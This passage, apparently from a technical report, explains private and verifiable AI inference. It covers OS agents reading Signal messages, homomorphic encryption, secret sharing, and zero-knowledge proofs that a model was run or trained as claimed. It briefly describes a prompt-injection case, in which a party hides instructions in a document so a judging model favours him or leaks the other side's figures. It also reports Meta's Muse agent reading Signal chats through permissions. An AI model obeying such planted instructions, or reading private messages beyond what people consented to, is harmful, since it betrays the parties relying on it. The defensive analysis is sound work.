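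Running the model on the phone avoids all of this, but phones can hold only small models. The main on-device model in Apple's 2024 system had about three billion weights, and the phone sent harder requests to a server. Knodel and colleagues recommend keeping assistants that need a server off until users opt in. In a group chat, however, one member who opts in exposes everyone's messages.

### Agents in the operating system

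The conflict has since spread to phones' operating systems. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) describes features from Google and Apple that analyze whatever is on the screen, including other companies' apps. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has called AI agents of this general kind a backdoor to private data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*. The word "backdoor" is slightly misleading, because the agents read messages that Signal has already decrypted for the user and do not get around the encryption.

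Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, objects that an AI agent may store text it captures from the screen or send it to a server, where Signal can no longer protect it. Signal now blocks screenshots by default on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. The block also stops users from taking ordinary screenshots unless they switch it off. It does not prevent an agent from reading files on the device, and Signal has been unable to offer it on Macs.

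Whittaker wants operating system makers to give developers a simple way to block all AI access to an app, and she wants those companies to document what their agents do with data. Secure processors would not resolve Signal's concern, because Apple, Google and Microsoft would still decide how much privacy people get.

Apple had met part of the demand a few weeks earlier. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed a new setting that lets users choose apps for Siri to ignore. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), Siri also stops reading the screen in those apps. But this leaves the decision to each user, and those who never find the setting expose the people they write to. Microsoft and Google declined to comment to Smalley (2026) for *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems*, and Apple did not immediately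 respond. Whittaker writes that Google and Apple are discussing the problem with Signal.

Meta has given a fuller defence of Muse, an agent that people install themselves. *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation'* (Ma, 2026) recounts a Meta employee's complaint that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal. Reuters then found that Muse could read Signal messages through Android's notifications without connecting to the app, as *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports. The same requests failed on an iPhone. *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives Meta's reply that these were isolated incidents and that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That may be true, but people who let an agent see their notifications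 may not realize that these include private messages, and the senders granted no permission.

### Adding and multiplying inside a ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on ciphertexts and return an encrypted answer that only the client can open. A toy version of a scheme that van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan published in 2010 shows how this is possible. The client chooses a secret number p, here 10,007. To encrypt a digit m, it picks random numbers q and e and computes

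c = p·q + 10·e + m

To decrypt, the client divides c by p, keeps the remainder, and reads off its last digit.

Suppose the client encrypts 3 with q = 52 and e = 4, which gives 520,407, and encrypts 2 with q = 31 and e = 6, which gives 310,279. The server adds the two ciphertexts and gets 830,686. The client divides this by 10,007 and gets a remainder of 105, whose last digit is 5, which is 3 + 2. If the server multiplies the ciphertexts instead, it gets 161,471,363,553. The remainder is then 2,666, whose last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2. The server does both calculations without knowing p or either digit. Real schemes use far larger numbers, since anyone could find a five-digit p by trying every five-digit number.

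The term 10·e is noise. Without it, every encryption of zero would be an exact multiple of p, and an attacker could find p by computing the greatest common divisor of a few of them. But the noise grows as the server computes on the ciphertexts. The original ciphertexts had remainders of 43 and 62 when divided by p. Adding them gave a remainder of 105, and multiplying them gave 2,666. If the server multiplies that product by the first ciphertext again, the remainder should be 114,638, which is larger than p. Dividing by p therefore leaves 4,561, and the client reads the last digit as 1 instead of 8.

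In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way to refresh a noisy ciphertext. The client gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. Decryption is itself a calculation, so the server can carry it out under encryption, using the noisy ciphertext and the encrypted key. The result is a new ciphertext for the same digit, with a fixed amount of noise regardless of how much had built up before. Cryptographers call this bootstrapping. It also assumes that publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe.

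Systems for language models often use CKKS, a scheme that is based on a structured form of LWE and packs thousands of decimal numbers into each ciphertext. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses ciphertexts that hold 16,384 numbers and allow 13 multiplications in a row before the next bootstrap. On an NVIDIA H100, a processor built for AI, one bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

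Much of a neural network's work is multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results, which suits homomorphic encryption well. But between these steps, the network needs other operations. Softmax, which determines how strongly each word influences the others, uses exponentials and a division, and another step divides by a square root. The server has to approximate these functions with polynomials. Each multiplication can at most double a polynomial's degree, so a polynomial of degree 64 needs at least six multiplications in a row, nearly half of the 13 available.

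Choosing the next word also takes a lot of computation. The server must not learn which word has the highest score, so it has to process every entry in the vocabulary. On unencrypted data, multiplying by the weights takes most of the computing time. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that with encryption, the non-linear functions take most of the computing time instead.

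### Splitting a secret among three parties

Secure multiparty computation divides data among several computers so that none of them can read it. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many errors an AI diagnostic tool has made in total, without disclosing their own counts. Hospital A has counted 120 errors, B 75 and C 210. Each splits its count into three shares, picking two at random from 0 to 999 and choosing the third so that all three add up to the count modulo 1,000. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other hospitals.

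| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count, 120 | 533 | 871 | 716 |
| B's count, 75 | 402 | 190 | 483 |
| C's count, 210 | 958 | 347 | 905 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 893 | 408 | 104 |

Each hospital adds up its column and publishes only the sum. The three sums add up to 1,405, or 405 modulo 1,000, which is the correct total. Any two shares of a count are random numbers that reveal nothing about it, so this secrecy needs no hardness assumption as long as nobody can listen in on the exchange.

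Multiplication requires more communication. To multiply two shared secrets x and y, the parties need shares of two random numbers a and b, and of the product ab, prepared in advance. They reveal x − a and y − b, which look random because a and b are. Then they use the identity

xy = ab + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b)

Since x − a and y − b are now public, each party can compute its share of xy without further messages. Comparing two numbers takes many rounds of such exchanges because the parties have to work on individual bits, so non-linear functions are slow here too.

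A client of an AI service might split a prompt into shares and send them to servers run by independent companies. The companies could read the prompt if they pooled their shares, so the client has to trust them not to. In other designs, the client and the provider compute together, and the provider's weights stay hidden from the client.

### What private inference costs

Das and colleagues audited 62 systems for private inference with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The largest model that any of these systems ran with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record from 2024. Public models have since passed a trillion weights. The table gives published results for four of the audited systems, followed by Kanpak and Unat's system, AR-HE.

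| System | Weights in the model | Set-up | Time per token | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties, with keys from a third | 7–13 billion | GPUs | 23–38 seconds, without preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| PUMA: three-party secret sharing | 7 billion | Fast local network, 20 Gbit/s | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee: homomorphic encryption and two-party computation | 7 billion | Ordinary processors | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |
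| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | Four A100 GPUs | 52 seconds when averaged over 32 requests; about 28 minutes for one | Not listed |
| AR-HE: homomorphic encryption | 124 million | One H100 GPU | 544 seconds | None between the prompt and the answer |

At PUMA's rate, a 200-token answer would take about nine hours and 420 gigabytes of traffic. AR-HE runs GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and takes 77 minutes to process the prompt and then nine minutes to generate each token, so a dozen tokens would take about three hours. But the client can go offline until the answer is ready. In earlier homomorphic systems, the client had to decrypt the scores and choose each token itself.

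These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because some leave out preparation, some assume an extra party that everyone trusts, and some are averaged over many requests. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable.

Projections for a model with 70 billion weights range from two minutes to four hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without encryption. Faster processors alone would not solve the problem, because the interactive methods would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

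Judging by results so far, such methods do not seem to scale to large language models, although Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, maintains that they scale despite being resource-intensive. Researchers keep finding large speedups. Kanpak and Unat cut the time per token almost ninefold, and *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports running up to 9.8 times faster than earlier hybrid systems. But encryption slows a large model by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, so closing the gap would take three to five successive tenfold improvements.

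### What the answer and the traffic reveal

Neither method limits what people can infer from the result. Hospitals B and C can together subtract their counts from 405 and learn that A had 120 errors. No protocol can prevent this, because it follows from the total that all three agreed to compute. If several hospitals used multiparty computation to train a model, the finished model could still reproduce patient records.

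The provider also usually learns the lengths of the prompt and the answer. AR-HE, for example, fixes both before the computation starts and treats them as public. Someone who records the encrypted prompts may eventually be able to decrypt them. Kanpak and Unat estimate the encryption's strength at 128 bits, but only against ordinary computers. The encryption uses large structured lattices, which are more exposed to Anthropic's quantum attack than the NIST standards are.

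The provider also has secrets, such as its model's weights. Suppose a lender's model multiplies 20 facts about an applicant by secret weights and adds a constant. A client who submits 20 zeros learns the constant. Twenty more applications, each with a single 1 and 19 zeros, reveal the weights. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on commercial prediction services. Large language models have too many weights for such a simple method, but a competitor can train its own model on the answers they give.

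Encryption makes such copying harder to stop, because a provider that cannot read the questions cannot notice suspicious patterns in them. It also cannot screen them for other misuse. Some people consider that an advantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* that Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, has said AI safety is building "a machinery of mass surveillance". He now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read, according to the same report.

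### Whether the answer is right

Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol and at most tries to learn from what it sees. A dishonest provider could run a smaller, cheaper model under encryption, and the client would decrypt a fluent answer with no sign of the substitution. The provider could also alter the answer. In the toy scheme, a server that adds 1 to a ciphertext changes an encrypted 5 into an encrypted 6 without knowing either number.

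For the same reason, no homomorphic scheme is secure in the stronger encryption game, where the attacker may request decryptions of other ciphertexts. The attacker could add 1 to the encrypted value it must guess, request the decryption of the result, and subtract 1. In practice, a client using CKKS also takes a risk if it shares its decrypted results with the server, because tiny errors in them can help the server recover the secret key.

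An honest provider may also return an answer slightly different from the original model's. Only seven of the 62 systems compute the original model exactly, and the rest approximate or modify it. Kanpak and Unat found steps at which the encrypted version of their model produced a different token from the original.

### An AI model as the trusted third party

Cryptographic protocols also need a question that can be stated as a precise calculation. For example, Alice and Bob can use a protocol to find out who earns more without revealing their incomes. Schneier's *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* gives examples that are much harder to formalize, such as which of two business plans is the riskier investment. People usually take such questions to someone both sides trust, but that person then learns each side's private information.

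*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes giving both sides' data to a capable AI model in an environment that restricts inputs and outputs, controls where information flows, and keeps no memory afterwards. In Schneier's version, Alice and Bob choose a model together, test it as much as they like, ask their question and then delete the model. He called the idea "mostly science fiction" in March 2025. Today's models can compare two business plans, so the main difficulty now is making the rest of the arrangement trustworthy.

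Whoever operates the computer could read both plans. Alice and Bob could run the model under multiparty computation, with the overhead given above, or on a secure processor. They would also have to trust that nobody kept a copy of the data. One of Schneier's readers asked how anyone would know that the data had been deleted. A cryptographic protocol has an advantage here because no single computer ever holds the readable data.

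Bob might also hide an instruction in his plan for the model to call his plan the safer one, or to repeat Alice's sales figures in the answer. Testing the model beforehand would not rule this out, because Bob can write the instruction after studying the same model. Restricting the answer to "Alice" or "Bob" would keep the figures out of it, but Bob could still influence which name the model gives.

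Even one-word answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. In the income example, if Bob can repeat the comparison with a different false income each time, each answer can halve the range in which Alice's income could lie, so 20 answers are enough to find any whole-dollar income up to about a million. This works just as well against a cryptographic protocol, so either arrangement needs a limit on the number of questions.

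Another reader objected that Alice and Bob could compare their incomes with a trivial program instead of a language model. They could, and the program would be easier to check. The proposal is useful only for questions that no short program can answer, and those questions often have no agreed definition of a correct answer. Although a proof can establish that a protocol identifies the larger of two incomes, nobody can prove that a model has identified the riskier of two business plans. Alice and Bob would have to accept the model's judgment much as they would accept a human adviser's.

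## Cryptographic proofs that a model was run or trained as claimed

A provider can substitute a cheaper model for the one it claims to run, whether it runs the model under encryption or reads every prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the examples of a routing service that switches models to save money and an intruder who tampers with the reply on its way out. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) adds that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

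A customer with the weights and enough hardware could check an answer by repeating the computation. Everyone else needs the provider to attach a proof that they can check with much less work than running the model.

### Convincing someone by answering random questions

In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier of a statement by answering questions that the verifier picks at random. Suppose Ann cannot tell red from green, and Ben wants to convince her that two balls have different colours. Ann puts both behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ben then says whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he is right every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 2^−20, or about one in a million.

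Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff worked out the theory of such proofs in 1985. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives the three properties that cryptographers usually require. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest verifier. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

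Cryptographers typically prove that a protocol is zero-knowledge by showing that the verifier could have written a realistic record of the conversation alone. Ann could do this because she knows when she swapped the balls and can fill in Ben's answers herself. Since she could have made the record up, it would not convince anyone else.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking a product takes much less computation than calculating it. To check that AB = C, the verifier picks a list r of n random numbers and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. The test takes only 3n² multiplications, because it multiplies a table by a list three times and each time takes n².

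Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a prover claims a product C whose last entry is 51. With r = (2, 3), the verifier computes Br = (28, 38), then A(Br) = (104, 236). Cr is (104, 239), so the verifier rejects the claim.

To bound the chance of error, suppose the verifier works modulo a prime p and picks each number in r evenly from 0 to p − 1. Let D = AB − C. If the claim is false, D has some nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The test passes only if Dr = 0, and for row i this means

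D_i1·r_1 + D_i2·r_2 + … + D_in·r_n = 0

For any fixed choice of the other numbers in r, exactly one value of r_j satisfies the equation, because D_ij is not zero. The verifier picks that value with probability 1/p. A false product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in two quintillion if p is close to 2^61.

Computing the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a typical size in a language model, takes 68.7 billion multiplications, while checking it takes 50.3 million, about 1,365 times fewer.

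The prover must fix C before learning r. A prover who knew that r would be (2, 3) could replace the bottom row of the product with the incorrect row (46, 48) and still pass the test, because 2 × 46 + 3 × 48 is also 236.

Freivalds' method requires the verifier to have A and B. A provider that keeps its weights secret cannot share them, and a customer who had them would still need to read every weight.

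### The sum-check protocol

A protocol from 1990, called sum-check, avoids this. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones. Take

g(x, y, z) = 2xy + 3yz + x

with all arithmetic modulo 101. The eight values add up to 14, and the prover claims so.

1. The prover leaves x open, adds up g over the four combinations of y and z, and sends the result, 8x + 3. The verifier sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 3 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 14. It then picks a random value, x = 5, where the prover's polynomial equals 43.
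2. The prover fixes x = 5, leaves y open, adds up over z, and sends 23y + 10. The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 33, which add up to 43. The verifier picks y = 20, where the polynomial equals 470, or 66 modulo 101.
3. The prover fixes y = 20 as well and sends 60z + 3. The values are 3 and 63, which add up to 66. The verifier picks z = 7, where the polynomial equals 423, or 19 modulo 101.
4. The verifier computes g(5, 20, 7) itself. The result is 625, or 19 modulo 101, so it accepts.

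Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 15. The true polynomial, 8x + 3, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send another, such as 9x + 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these meet at x = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover is committed to another false claim. If the verifier picks 5, for example, the prover has claimed a value of 48 when the true value is 43. It then has to send another false polynomial in the next round. In the last step, the verifier computes the true value itself and rejects the claim if it doesn't match. The chance that a false sum goes undetected is at most 3/101 with three rounds, and at most vd/p for v variables that each appear to a power of at most d.

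The verifier saves more work as the number of variables grows. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier only checks 30 short polynomials and evaluates g once.

Each entry of a matrix product is also a sum, so sum-check applies once the prover turns the tables into polynomials. The prover writes the row and column numbers in binary and uses the polynomial that is linear in each digit and matches the table wherever all the digits are 0 or 1. A table with the two entries 3 and 7 becomes 3 + 4x, which also has values outside the table, such as 43 at x = 10. Column numbers below 4,096 fit in 12 binary digits, so checking the product at a random point takes 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only one value of A's polynomial and one of B's.

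### From a conversation to a SNARK

If A holds secret weights, the verifier cannot compute that value itself, so the provider publishes a polynomial commitment to its weights in advance. An ordinary commitment has to be opened all at once, but this kind lets the provider later disclose the polynomial's value at any point the verifier asks for and prove that the value is consistent with the commitment, without disclosing the weights.

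Some systems, including *NanoZK* (2026), build these commitments from elliptic curves, and their proofs are only kilobytes in size. Others use hash functions, so their proofs are much larger but should resist attacks by quantum computers. If December's undisclosed weaknesses affect elliptic curves, someone might be able to open a curve-based commitment to weights other than the original ones and prove false statements about a model.

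The verifier would still have to stay online and send random numbers. According to a history of the field by the audit firm zkSecurity, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed this requirement in 1986, a year after the first work on zero knowledge. The prover hashes the statement and everything it has sent so far, and uses the result in place of the verifier's next random number. In the example, the prover would hash the polynomial g, the claimed sum and the message 8x + 3 to get x. It would then append 23y + 10 to these inputs and hash everything again to get y. Anyone can recompute the hashes later, so a single file can convince any number of people.

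A dishonest prover can't tailor its message to the challenge, because changing the message produces an unrelated challenge. But it can make attempts in private until one succeeds. If each attempt succeeded with probability 3/101, it would need about 34 attempts on average. Designers therefore use numbers so large that no feasible number of attempts is likely to succeed.

The result is a SNARK, a "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Argument" means that soundness holds only against attackers with feasible amounts of computing power. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find other weights that fit the same commitment.

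### Turning a transformer into whole numbers

These protocols work with whole numbers modulo a prime p, while language models use fractions. The prover multiplies each number by a fixed scale, such as 2^16, and rounds to the nearest whole number, so 0.7312 becomes 47,920. If the result is negative, such as −3, the prover represents it as p − 3.

Multiplying two converted numbers also multiplies their scales, so the prover has to divide the product by 2^16 and round again. If the scale were 100 and the product 1,234, the prover would supply a quotient of 12 and a remainder of 34. The verifier would check that 12 × 100 + 34 = 1,234 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99.

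That last condition isn't an equation, and neither are the exponentials in softmax. The prover handles both with lookup tables. Suppose a public table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the prover claims that all the numbers in its secret list are in the table. If the list is 2, 5, 5, the prover commits to the list and to how often each table entry occurs in it: once, never and twice. The verifier then picks a random X, and the prover shows that

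1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 5) + 1/(X + 5) = 1/(X + 2) + 0/(X + 3) + 2/(X + 5)

If the secret list contained a 4, the left side would include 1/(X + 4). No choice of counts could reproduce that term on the right, except at a few values of X. To prove that it computed a function correctly, the prover uses a table that pairs each input with its output.

A table of exponentials for every 32-bit input would have more than four billion rows. But exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b), so the prover can split the input into two 16-bit parts, look up the exponential of each in a table with 65,536 rows, and multiply the results. zkLLM, a 2024 system from the University of Waterloo, introduced this approach for softmax. *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, also from Waterloo, describes zkLLM as the first working method for language models with up to 13 billion weights.

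The prover then joins the pieces. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, which starts from the model's output and works backwards. The proof for each layer reduces a claim about that layer's output to one claim about its input and another about its weights. The only claims left at the end are about the prompt, which the verifier has, and the committed weights. *NanoZK* instead makes a separate proof for each layer and links the proofs with hashes, so that many machines can work at once. A customer who checked only some of those layers would not have the full guarantee.

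A model writes its answer one token at a time, but a prover can run the model once over the prompt and the finished answer. This single pass gives the model's prediction at every position, and the prover can then show that each token in the answer matches. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) does this because proving the generation step by step would take much more computation for long answers.

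### The statement that the customer can check

A valid proof shows that the prover knows weights that match commitment c and that the agreed model design, run with those weights, gives output y on input x.

A SNARK shows that the prover knows weights that match the commitment and produce the answer, meaning that the prover actually has them. A proof that such weights merely exist would be useless. As with a hash, many possible weights files match one commitment, although nobody can feasibly find two of them, and for almost any answer, some matching file would probably produce it.

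The customer has to get c from a reliable source, such as the developer's signed announcement or an evaluator's report. The input x has to include everything the model read, so if the provider puts hidden instructions before the customer's question, the customer needs to see them or at least a commitment to them. Models usually generate text partly at random, so unless the protocol fixes the random numbers beforehand, a provider could generate a hundred replies and prove only the one it prefers as the output y.

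The proof also covers the whole-number version of the model. Rounding normally reduces accuracy only slightly, but when two words are almost equally likely, the converted model may choose a different one from the original. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of precision among the main obstacles to such proofs, along with the computation that non-linear functions require. A provider that wants to prove its replies may therefore have to serve the converted version to customers.

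### What proofs of inference cost

In 2024, zkLLM needed about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Gailly and colleagues argue that zkLLM deals with particular components, such as softmax, rather than a complete answer, so this figure may understate the full proving time. They make a similar criticism of *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reported speedups of 279 and 185 times over two earlier systems but, they say, only partly implemented the proof of a single token.

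Later work addressed larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* collects other published figures, including those from Xie and colleagues, who proved Llama-3 inference on a single processor core, and from the start-up Attestable. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

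| System | Model | Hardware | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 2.6 tokens per second | 188 KB | 4 seconds |
| Xie and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3, 8 billion | One processor core | 150 seconds per token | – | – |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 | – | 86 tokens per minute | – | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 4.6 to 8.3 MB | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
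| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |

FlashProve is fast partly because the prover's work depends mostly on the weights used for each token, and Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion. FlashProve moves the weights through the GPU a few layers at a time, so one 80-gigabyte GPU is enough if the computer has about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests.

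The speed of 110 tokens per second is for batches of 24 requests, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that such a batch takes nearly four minutes. A request on its own runs at 17 tokens per second, so proving one of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, takes about a minute. These proofs therefore suit an auditor, who can wait, better than someone in the middle of a chat. The maximum covers the prompt and answer together and is perhaps 750 words, which rules out most documents.

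Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it with ordinary software, and 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. A provider that uses 1,000 GPUs to serve customers would need another 72,000 to prove every reply. If it committed to all its replies and had to prove a random 1% of them, it would need another 720. Other methods skip the full proof and check a random part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares one of these methods with zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model. zkLLM took 388 seconds, while the faster method took milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

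Attestable's figures look about as good as FlashProve's, but FlashProve's deserve more weight because its code and specification are public. Gemma 4 uses all 31 billion of its weights for every token, so at 53 tokens per second Attestable's prover processes nearly as many weights per second as FlashProve does. It also accepts up to 16,000 tokens, and its proofs are smaller and quicker to check. But the company did not name its proof system when it launched or publish an analysis of its soundness, so customers have little more than its word that the proofs are sound. noze points out that outsiders could neither rerun the tests nor examine the claim of 100-bit security.

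The overhead will probably keep falling, though it may not disappear. A prover can prove a large matrix product correct with less extra arithmetic than computing it took. Most of the overhead comes from the commitments, the non-linear functions, and the large-number arithmetic, which GPUs do much more slowly than their usual low-precision work. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured an overhead of 110 to 190 times for each non-linear operation and proved a lower bound that matches it up to a constant factor. The bound leaves room for constant-factor improvements, which matter a great deal to someone paying for GPUs.

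### Proofs of training

A proof of training can show that a developer trained on a particular dataset, which a signature on the dataset or a commitment to it does not show. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights, the order of the data and any random numbers the run uses. If it did not commit to the order and the random numbers, it could try many runs and present the one that suited it. For every step of the run, the developer then proves that it ran the data through the model correctly, calculated the change to each weight correctly, and made those changes. Each step's proof also includes a check of the previous proof, so the last one covers the whole run and the developer does not need to keep a separate proof for every step.

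Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. Liang and colleagues report that it takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier with roughly 10 million weights. The Waterloo group reports about one minute per step for networks of a similar size. Proving that a run also followed the rules of differential privacy has taken around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset.

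Fine-tuning a finished model is easier to prove, because a common method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small tables added to them. *zkLoRA* (2025) combined LoRA with zero-knowledge proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for its smaller tables and 31.2 seconds for tables twice as wide. With the smaller tables, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under a fifth of a second. Such proofs are already practical for a company that adapts an existing model to its own documents.

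Kaizen is far too slow to prove that a frontier model was trained from scratch as claimed. The largest training runs had passed 10^26 arithmetic operations by 2025. One training step of VGG-11 on a batch of 16 small images takes very roughly 1.5 × 10^10 operations, so Kaizen proves about 16 million operations a second. At that rate, proving 10^26 operations would take nearly 200 billion years.

FlashProve offers a more hopeful comparison, although it proves only inference. Counting two operations per weight per token, it proves about 3.7 trillion operations a second on one H100, a GPU that might perform 400 trillion a second in training. If training could be proved at the same rate, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to complete the run and about eight and a half years to prove it.

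Even that is optimistic. FlashProve's test used 4-bit weights, and training needs higher precision because many weight updates are tiny. The weights also change at every step, so the developer would have to commit to them again each time. Nobody has proved the backward pass of training at anything like this scale. A proof of a full frontier run would therefore cost at least a hundred times as much as the run, and probably much more.

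Liang and colleagues avoid the problem with zkLLMPoT, which instead proves how well the finished model scores on text that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. Although the paper's title includes "proof of training", the proof does not show which data the developer used.

### When false statements pass

The security proof for Fiat and Shamir's method treats the hash as a truly random function. Theorists had long known protocols for which the method fails with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on GKR, a protocol which people use in practice. GKR links sum-checks through the layers of a computation, much as the proofs for transformers do.

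The attack resembles the one on Freivalds' check, in which a prover who knew r could make a false product pass. A hash function is a computation, so a program can contain one. Khovratovich and colleagues wrote a program that recomputes the prover's commitment and its hash while running, and so obtains the challenge, which is the only point the verifier will test. The program then adjusts its output so that a false claim about the output holds at that point, and the verifier accepts. Switching to another hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can put that one in the program instead. The researchers also showed that, for any program and any desired output, they can write a second program that behaves identically to the first but for which they can "prove" that output.

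The attacker has to write or alter the program. The attack does not apply if the verifier chooses an ordinary program that does not compute the hash. It also fails against a live verifier, whose random numbers no program can compute in advance. Services that prove any program a customer submits are the most exposed. Systems that use one proof to verify another also need care, because verifying a proof involves computing the hash. Designers can protect against the attack by choosing a hash that takes more successive steps than the program can perform.

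For language models the danger seems small at present, because the verifier knows the model's design and an ordinary transformer does not compute the hash. But the weights are secret, and a neural network can imitate a logic circuit, so someone might be able to choose weights that hide the hash computation. Khovratovich and colleagues did not build such a model.

Simple mistakes with the same method have been more dangerous in practice. In April 2025 the developers of the Solana blockchain repaired code that left some of the prover's values out of the hash. An attacker could have chosen those values after seeing the challenge, then forged proofs and created tokens from nothing. The developers knew of no one who had done so.

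*SoK: What Don't We Know?* (2024), a survey of security failures in SNARKs by Chaliasos and colleagues, collected 141 vulnerabilities. Most were in the equations that describe the computation, and nearly all of those arose because an equation or condition was left out. Suppose a prover has to show the result of dividing 1,234 by 100. If the developer forgets to require a remainder between 0 and 99, the prover can claim a quotient of 50 and a remainder of −3,766, because 50 × 100 − 3,766 = 1,234. A dishonest provider could use this freedom at many points in a model to steer its answer, and the proof would still pass. Ordinary testing rarely finds the mistake, because an honest prover always supplies the right quotient.

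The software that translates a program into equations can also have bugs, and so can the verifier. zkSecurity warns that one error anywhere in this chain can undermine the security of the whole system.

Sometimes a sound proof proves slightly the wrong statement. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) examines zero-knowledge certificates that a neural network is fair or that small changes to its input will not change its decision. The methods behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but the conversion to whole numbers introduces rounding errors that earlier systems ignored. Suppose a network approves a loan when its score is above zero, and the certificate is meant to guarantee approval for every applicant in a certain range. If the lowest possible score in that range is −0.001 and the conversion turns it into 0.001, the certificate will be valid but some applicants in the range will be refused.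 Baluta's system rounds every bound in the safe direction.

Anthropic and its partners used formal verification to try to rule out such errors in FlashProve. They stated the protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that it is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The fast verifier for normal use is written in C++. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, which is good evidence that the two always agree but does not prove it. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand.

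No part of the prover has been formally verified. This does not affect soundness, because a sound verifier rejects false statements no matter what software produced them. But secrecy does depend on the prover, because a bug in how it handles random numbers could lead it to publish valid proofs that gradually leak the weights.

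## Checking computation by re-running and sampling

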